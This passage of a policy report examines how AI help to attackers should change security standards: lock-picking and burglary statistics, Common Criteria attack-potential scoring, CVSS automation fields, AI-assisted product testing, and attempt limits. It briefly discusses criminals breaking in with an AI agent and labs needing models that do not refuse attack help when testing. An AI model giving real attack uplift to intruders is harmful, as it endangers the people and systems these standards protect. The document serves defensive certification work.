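Hiroshima's figures give more detail about the remainder. Burglars had a duplicate key in 7% of cases and opened the lock in some other way in 2%, or about 12 of the year's 581 cases. That 2% probably includes picking, but it may include other methods too.

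Figures for Britain also suggest that burglars favour simple methods. In ADT's *The 2025 burglary report* (2025), burglars forced a lock in 27% of cases, used an unlocked door in 21% and had a key in 4%. Forcing a lock usually breaks it, and ADT reports damage to an outside door in 66% of cases. ADT sells alarms, but ClearScore's *Burglary Statistics UK* gives similar shares for forced locks and unlocked doors. The official source for England and Wales is ONS's *Nature of crime tables* (2025), based on a large survey of victims.

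These statistics may undercount picking, which can leave little visible damage. A victim may wrongly think they left the door unlocked, and the police may record the method as unknown, as they did for 11% of cases in Hiroshima. Even if burglars picked the lock in all of those cases, picking would still be much less common there than entry through an unlocked door.

Okayama Prefecture tells residents that about 70% of burglars give up if getting in takes more than five minutes.

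Picking hasn't always been rare. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2005* (2005) records 29,211 burglaries with lock-picking tools in 2000, falling to 4,355 in 2004:

| Year | Burglaries with lock-picking tools |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 29,211 |
| 2001 | 19,568 |
| 2002 | 19,121 |
| 2003 | 9,351 |
| 2004 | 4,355 |

The 2008 press report attributes the decline to better locks and a law against lock-picking that took effect in 2003. Oita Prefectural Police's *特殊開錠用具の所持の禁止等に関する法律等の趣旨、要点及び運用上の留意事項について* (2025) explains that the law bans the possession of special unlocking tools, with the aim of stopping burglars before they reach a building. The law can't explain the whole decline, since cases had already fallen by a third between 2000 and 2001. But both measures affected parts of lock-picking that a chatbot's explanation doesn't make easier.

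Some burglars switched to another way of opening locked doors. Reports of that method rose about fivefold in 2003, to 4,366, then fell to 1,763 the next year. The 2003 increase was about 3,500 cases, while picking fell by nearly 10,000, so the switch offset at most about a third of the drop in picking.

Burglary figures are weak evidence about an intruder who wants to enter one particular office without leaving a trace. Breaking a window would leave one, so picking may matter much more to that person. But someone with a valuable target has reason to practice for 40 hours, or to pay somebody who already has the skill, so saving three hours of study is unlikely to decide whether the break-in happens.

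## How should standards that assume attacker effort respond?

Standards bodies should have evaluators attack products with current AI tools and adjust scores based on the results, instead of guessing how much skill AI replaces. For logins, they should also require protections that work regardless of the attacker's skill, such as limits on attempts. Standards for mechanical locks need much less change. So far, certification bodies have mostly addressed one narrow use of AI, analyzing signals from chips, and have only begun to discuss the rest.

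### What the schemes have done so far

The most concrete change is a guide on machine learning that BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, has added to AIS 46, the document evaluators in the German scheme use to assess cryptography. BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance* lists the guide alongside others for particular types of key. The guide covers side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures physical signals from a chip, such as its power use, to work out the secret key. These signals are faint and noisy, but a neural network can learn to pick out the useful part.

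BSI knew from experience that neural networks can help recover a key from power measurements. A BSI team used one to win two categories of an international contest in 2018, then adapted it for the 2020 contest and won every prize awarded. But BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* says that machine learning generally gets the best results when combined with expert knowledge of where a system might leak information. These networks therefore make experts more capable, and are very different from the chatbots and agents that help novices.

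The wider Common Criteria community is at an earlier stage. The programme for its annual conference, the ICCC (Rome, 28 September to 1 October 2026), included an hour-long panel on AI in evaluation, with the calculation of attack potential among its topics. The panel's abstract, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, also lists risks for laboratories, such as unreliable AI analysis and evaluators losing their skills. In ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), an official from Italy's cybersecurity agency proposes that certification should evolve rather than be replaced. These abstracts describe what speakers planned to cover and don't show that anyone has agreed on an answer.

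ISO/IEC 18045, the manual that Common Criteria evaluators follow, reached its fourth edition in May 2026, though apparently not because of AI. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists the main changes as updated terminology, updated work steps for evaluators and alignment with the companion standard, none of which specifically concerns attack potential or AI.

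A less prominent change is that Annex B, on vulnerability assessment, is now "normative", meaning evaluators have to follow it. In a 2024 draft, which appears in CEN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the same annex was "informative", or advisory. In earlier editions, that annex included the method for calculating attack potential. If the new edition does too, evaluators may now have less freedom to depart from the method when AI makes its assumptions look dated.

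Two other standards in preparation concern products that contain AI, not attackers who use it. ISO/IEC 25959 will define an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, according to the *Liaison Statement* (2026) from the working group in charge, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3. The table could help evaluators score attempts to fool a face reader. ISO/IEC 26160 will adapt the Common Criteria to AI functions inside products. Neither standard is meant to set how many points an evaluator should remove because someone attacking a smartcard has a chatbot. Both are also some way off. ISO/IEC 25959 was still a working draft in March, and one of its editors says in ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) that the team is still developing attack scenarios.

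### Rescoring expertise and time

A committee could award fewer points for expertise and time, on the grounds that AI makes both less of an obstacle to attackers. This change would be quick to make and would apply to every new evaluation at once. Manufacturers whose products are near a threshold would be hurt most, because losing a single point can lower a product's rating.

But a uniform cut would affect some of the wrong products. Suppose two attacks on smartcards both need an expert, one to write analysis software and the other to operate a focused ion beam. An AI agent may do much of the first job, but it can't operate the beam. If the committee cut the identification points for an expert from five to two, both attacks would score three points lower. The maker of a card vulnerable to the second attack might then have to fix it, even though AI hadn't made that attack easier.

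Under ENISA's rules, evaluators rate an attack by what a real attacker would need, so they can already account for AI assistance. If a proficient person with a widely available AI agent could carry out the attack, they can rate the expertise as "proficient". But two laboratories might disagree about what the agent can do and rate the same attack differently. Regularly updated worked examples from the certification bodies would probably help more than a new rating table.

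Any general figure would also be a guess without an uplift trial on smartcards. ISO/IEC 25959's editors may later check their scores against a model product. The Common Criteria community could run a similar check for attackers who use AI, by giving proficient people an AI agent and comparing them with experts who don't have one.

New tables take a long time to reach laboratories. In March 2026, the Common Criteria users' forum reported that its members were having significant difficulty moving to the 2022 edition (CCUF, 2026). The next edition came out two months later. A table written around the AI of 2026 could be badly out of date by the time most evaluators were using it.

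Rescoring also makes ratings from different years harder to compare. A buyer might see "High" on a card certified in 2025 and on another certified in 2028 without knowing that the second had passed a harder test. Keeping the table fixed doesn't really solve this, because the same rating would represent less protection over time if AI makes attacks easier. ENISA's scores can already fall as knowledge of an attack spreads, so they were never a permanent scale. Certification bodies could at least show buyers the difference by printing the date next to each rating, along with the AI tools they assumed attackers had.

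### Recording automation separately

Another way to keep scores comparable is to leave them unchanged and record the effect of AI in a separate field. Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of individual flaws from 0 to 10, has a somewhat similar optional field called "Automatable". Analysts can use it to record whether attackers could automate attacks on a flaw across many targets. The options are yes, no and not defined. According to CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)*, "yes" means attackers can reliably automate all four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.

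The field covers any kind of automation, not only AI. It doesn't change the severity score, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. But a security team can use it to decide what to fix first. If two flaws have the same score and attackers can automate attacks on only one, that one is likely to threaten far more organisations.

The word "reliably" may make the definition too strict for AI agents. The criminals' agent in the NorForge research failed about 90% of the time, so an analyst could reasonably call it unreliable and answer "no", even though it let the criminals break in with little effort. An answer can also go out of date when an agent learns to do a step that used to need a person.

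Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, proposed a score specifically for AI. An analyst takes the same four steps and asks up to three questions about each, stopping at the first "yes":

| Question about the step | Score if yes |
|---|---|
| Do ready-made AI tools, models or automation exist for it? | 0 |
| If not, are there datasets for training a suitable model? | 1 |
| If not, can existing tools generate training data automatically? | 2 |
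| None of these | 3 |

The overall score is the lowest of the four, since Mehra and colleagues reason that one step made easy by AI leaves the flaw more exposed as a whole. A low score therefore means more danger, the reverse of CVSS. They rated two real flaws, one in a website's login page and one in a network switch:

| Step | Login page | Network switch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | 2 | 3 |
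| Preparing the attack | 0 | Skipped |
| Delivering it | 0 | Skipped |
| Exploiting the flaw | Skipped | Skipped |
| **Overall** | **0** | **3** |

The switch scored 3 because an attacker would need physical access to an organisation, or contacts inside it, just to find out whether it had one. Mehra and colleagues knew of no AI tool that could help with that.

The login page's score of 0 reflects whether AI help is available, not how much easier AI makes the attack. Chatbots can help with the two steps that scored 0, but Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that neither step needs AI. The method therefore gives the same score to an attack that was always easy and one that AI has made easy.

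The result can also depend on which steps the analyst leaves unscored. Mehra and colleagues did not score the last step for the switch because ordinary automation would suit it better than AI. But elsewhere in their paper, they count easy automation as a ready-made tool and score it 0. Scoring the switch's last step the same way would have lowered its overall score from 3 to 0.

The questions about datasets also suit an earlier period, when an attacker might have had to train a model for each task. General-purpose agents can now attempt many computer tasks without special training. Many software flaws would therefore score 0, so the method would no longer help anyone decide which to fix first. The method also assumes an attacker with unlimited resources and good AI skills, so it can't represent a novice. Mehra and colleagues say they still need to check their scores against real attacks.

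Evaluations of access controls would be more useful if they recorded two attack potential scores for each attack, one without AI and one with it. The first would stay comparable with scores on older certificates, and the second would show buyers how hard the attack is now.

### Attacking products with current AI tools

To work out the second score, evaluators would have to try the attacks with AI, which would give them evidence about what AI can do to a particular product. A card's rating depends on the easiest attack the evaluators know of, and AI might find an easier one. Adjusting the points for expertise wouldn't reveal that new attack.

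BSI makes a similar argument for its side-channel work, saying that evaluators need to know the strongest attack methods to judge whether a product resists them. Evaluators may also need AI just to keep up with manufacturers. In ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), Italian certification officials warn that manufacturers' use of AI in development is making products harder for people to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation.

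Computing might be a small part of the cost, since running agents in AISI's tests cost far less than months of skilled laboratory work. Confidentiality is a bigger problem. Manufacturers show laboratories secret designs and may object if these designs end up on an AI company's servers. A laboratory could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would be some months behind the best ones. The laboratory would also need a model that doesn't refuse to help, or the test would understate what an attacker could do using a model without safeguards.

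Evaluations should also be reproducible, so that a second laboratory can reach the same verdict as the first, but an AI agent may do something different each time it runs. A German test laboratory cites this requirement in ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria* (2026) as a reason to look critically at where AI tools can help.

When an agent finds a working attack, this isn't much of a problem, because an evaluator can write down the steps and repeat them without the agent. When it finds nothing, the product may be secure or the agent may have been unlucky. Suppose that an agent has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it runs, and that the runs are independent:

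| Number of runs | Chance of missing the flaw every time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

A scheme could set a minimum number of runs and a computing budget, and require laboratories to record the exact model. Runs of the same model aren't fully independent, because a model that handles a type of flaw badly may miss it every time. Laboratories should therefore use more than one model. Human evaluators also differ in what they notice, so it's fairer to compare the models' consistency with theirs than to expect perfect consistency.

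Laboratory results may also overstate the real-world danger. They probably do so only slightly for smartcards, because a thief can work on a stolen card in private, much as a laboratory does. But on a company network, defenders may notice the attack and stop it, as they did in some of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests. Evaluators of networked products should therefore record both whether an attack worked and whether it would have set off an alarm.

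Loss of skills, a risk the Rome panel listed, would develop more slowly. If AI finds most of the flaws, junior evaluators get less practice at finding them, and a laboratory may eventually have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong. Schemes could reduce this risk by requiring evaluators to do some testing without AI.

### Shorter certificates and earlier reassessment

A certificate applies to a particular version and configuration of a product. It doesn't show that the product is secure today (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*). The sec-certs website, which tracks Common Criteria certificates, lists one in *Processing updates* that is dated 2 November 2026 and will move to the archive five years later.

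If the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026 held for five years, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would grow about 7,000-fold. That trend is too short to rely on over five years, but even AISI's earlier estimate of eight months would mean growth of about 180-fold.

Annual certificates would make manufacturers face newer attacks, but would also require much more laboratory work. If each renewal took three person-months, as a chip's first evaluation does, four renewals would add a person-year. Keeping up with new flaws in complex software already takes a lot of time and money, according to Red Hat Research's *Security certification research highlighted at the International Common Criteria Conference*. Schemes could limit the extra work by fixing the length of each evaluation or by monitoring products between evaluations. The full programme from ICCC includes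 talks on a fixed-time scheme at BSI and on monitoring after certification in Canada.

Making certificates expire earlier also wouldn't remove products already in use. Bank customers would still carry the old cards, and landlords would still have the old readers on their doors. Shorter validity periods mainly help people choosing what to buy next.

Reassessing products only when AI capabilities change would avoid some unnecessary renewals, but someone has to decide which changes count. If every new record on a hacking test triggered reassessment, products would have needed it several times in 2026. Certification bodies could set a narrower trigger using the score that evaluators already give them for each attack. A card whose easiest attack scores 31, the minimum for a High rating, needs reassessing as soon as there is good evidence that AI makes that attack easier, while a card that scores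 38 can wait for evidence of a much larger effect.

Whatever the timing, reassessment shouldn't delay security updates. A certificate covers one version of a product, so customers stay exposed for longer if the manufacturer must certify an update before releasing it. The Italian officials warn that once an update is out, attackers can use AI to analyse it within minutes and find weaknesses, which makes slow installation more dangerous too. Another talk in the Rome programme, by an employee of the chip maker NXP, was about moving from "certify before patching" to managing risk over a product's life.

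### Relying on what AI doesn't reduce

Standards can also demand things that AI can't easily supply, such as laboratory instruments, physical presence or an enormous number of guesses.

Longer secrets are usually the easiest of these to adopt. Each extra bit in a random secret doubles the number of possibilities, so ten extra bits cancel a thousandfold increase in guessing speed. In a random password drawn from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard, two more characters multiply the possibilities by 8,836. With a password manager, the extra length takes the user almost no effort. But this arithmetic doesn't apply to passwords that people invent, and length doesn't stop phishing. Longer cryptographic keys protect against known methods, but a mathematical discovery could make some of the extra length worthless.

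Chip designers can make attacks require more equipment. BSI explains that the fewer signals a chip gives off, the more an attacker must spend on instruments and the more measurements they must collect. A smartcard scheme could require a minimum equipment score as well as a minimum total, so that a card couldn't earn its rating mainly because experts are scarce. This would probably make some cards more expensive, and it would fail others that are hard to attack.

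A minimum like that would work only if evaluators scored instruments and software separately. Otherwise, a card could meet the minimum by getting credit for requiring attack software that an AI agent could write.

Requiring physical presence can stop attacks from spreading. For example, a smart lock could require someone to press a button on the inside of the door before it accepts a new owner. An attacker who found a serious flaw in the manufacturer's servers then couldn't use it to take ownership of thousands of locks without getting into each house. But someone who rents out a holiday home couldn't transfer control from another city, so manufacturers may resist this rule.

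AI could eventually help attackers with any of these factors. Robots are getting better at handling objects, for instance, and machine learning may reduce the number of measurements that a side-channel attack needs. Standards bodies would therefore have to review the list, though probably less often than the scores for skill.

### Requiring controls that work at any skill level

Some protections don't require anyone to estimate the attacker's skill. For example, if a door keypad uses random four-digit codes and pauses for ten minutes after every five wrong attempts, trying all 10,000 codes takes about two weeks, whether the attacker is a beginner or an expert with the latest AI system. NIST's limit on failed logins similarly makes most improvements in password guessing irrelevant.

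Passkeys similarly protect against phishing, however convincing the message. A standard requiring passkeys for firewall administrators would have prevented most of the FortiGate break-ins, and its writers would not have needed to predict what AI could do in 2026.

Stricter standards mainly burden legitimate users. People forget codes and lose phones, and organisations have to pay staff to help them. A strict limit on attempts also lets a malicious person lock someone else out by repeatedly entering the wrong password. Temporary delays reduce this problem but give an attacker more guesses over time.

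A more serious limitation is that each of these controls blocks only certain routes of attack. Limiting attempts doesn't help if the software that counts them has a flaw, and AI agents are increasingly good at finding software flaws. A passkey doesn't help if the company will restore access to anyone who passes a weak video check. Standards should therefore cover account recovery as strictly as login, and evaluators should still use AI to attack the whole system.

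### Will defenders' gains cancel out attackers' gains?

A standard that lowers scores because attackers have AI might seem one-sided, since manufacturers can also use AI to find flaws.

This objection is a good reason not to cut every product's points by the same amount, but it doesn't count against testing. If a manufacturer has used AI to remove the easy attacks, evaluators will find that the easiest remaining attack is harder, and the product will score better. Evaluators don't need to predict whether attackers or manufacturers will gain more from AI.

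Defenders may gain later than attackers, however. In testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), Google said that defenders would use AI to make software safer but that attackers might have the initiative in the short term. It expected AI agents to help attackers exploit slow updates and overworked security teams. Google sells security services and so benefits from such warnings, but slow updates are a real problem, and an old door reader may never get an update.

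Products that nobody can update should therefore have to meet a higher standard at the start. For a card that will stay in use for many years, a scheme could require, for example, a score of 38 where 31 is now enough. This seven-point safety margin equals the loss in the earlier invented example, and a real margin would have to come from tests with AI.

### Which responses suit which controls?

The five responses are useful for different products:

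| Response | Mechanical locks | Smartcards and electronic locks | Online logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore expertise and time | Little to rescore | Yes, attack by attack | Rarely relevant, since the rules set requirements instead of scores |
| Test with current AI | Low priority | High priority | High priority, with defenders present |
| Reassess sooner | When a new way of opening the lock becomes known | When AI threatens a product with a thin margin | Continuously, since the operator can update the service |
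| Rely on what AI doesn't reduce | Already the basis of most tests | Instruments and physical presence | Long random secrets |
| Require controls that work at any skill level | Mostly impossible | Attempt limits on keypads and cards | Attempt limits and phishing-resistant logins |

A mechanical lock can't count failed attempts or receive an update, so two of the best digital responses aren't available for it. It also needs them less, because most lock tests already assume a skilled attacker. But the tests' weakness is that they leave out some methods of attack. Standards bodies could require manufacturers to state on the packaging which kinds of attack the test covered, much as Tobias was asking in 2010.

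Many doors now need both kinds of standard. The owner of an office with a card reader should ask for the door's resistance time. For the reader, the owner should ask for the attack potential it is rated to resist, the date of its last evaluation, and a commitment to provide updates for as long as it is likely to stay in use.
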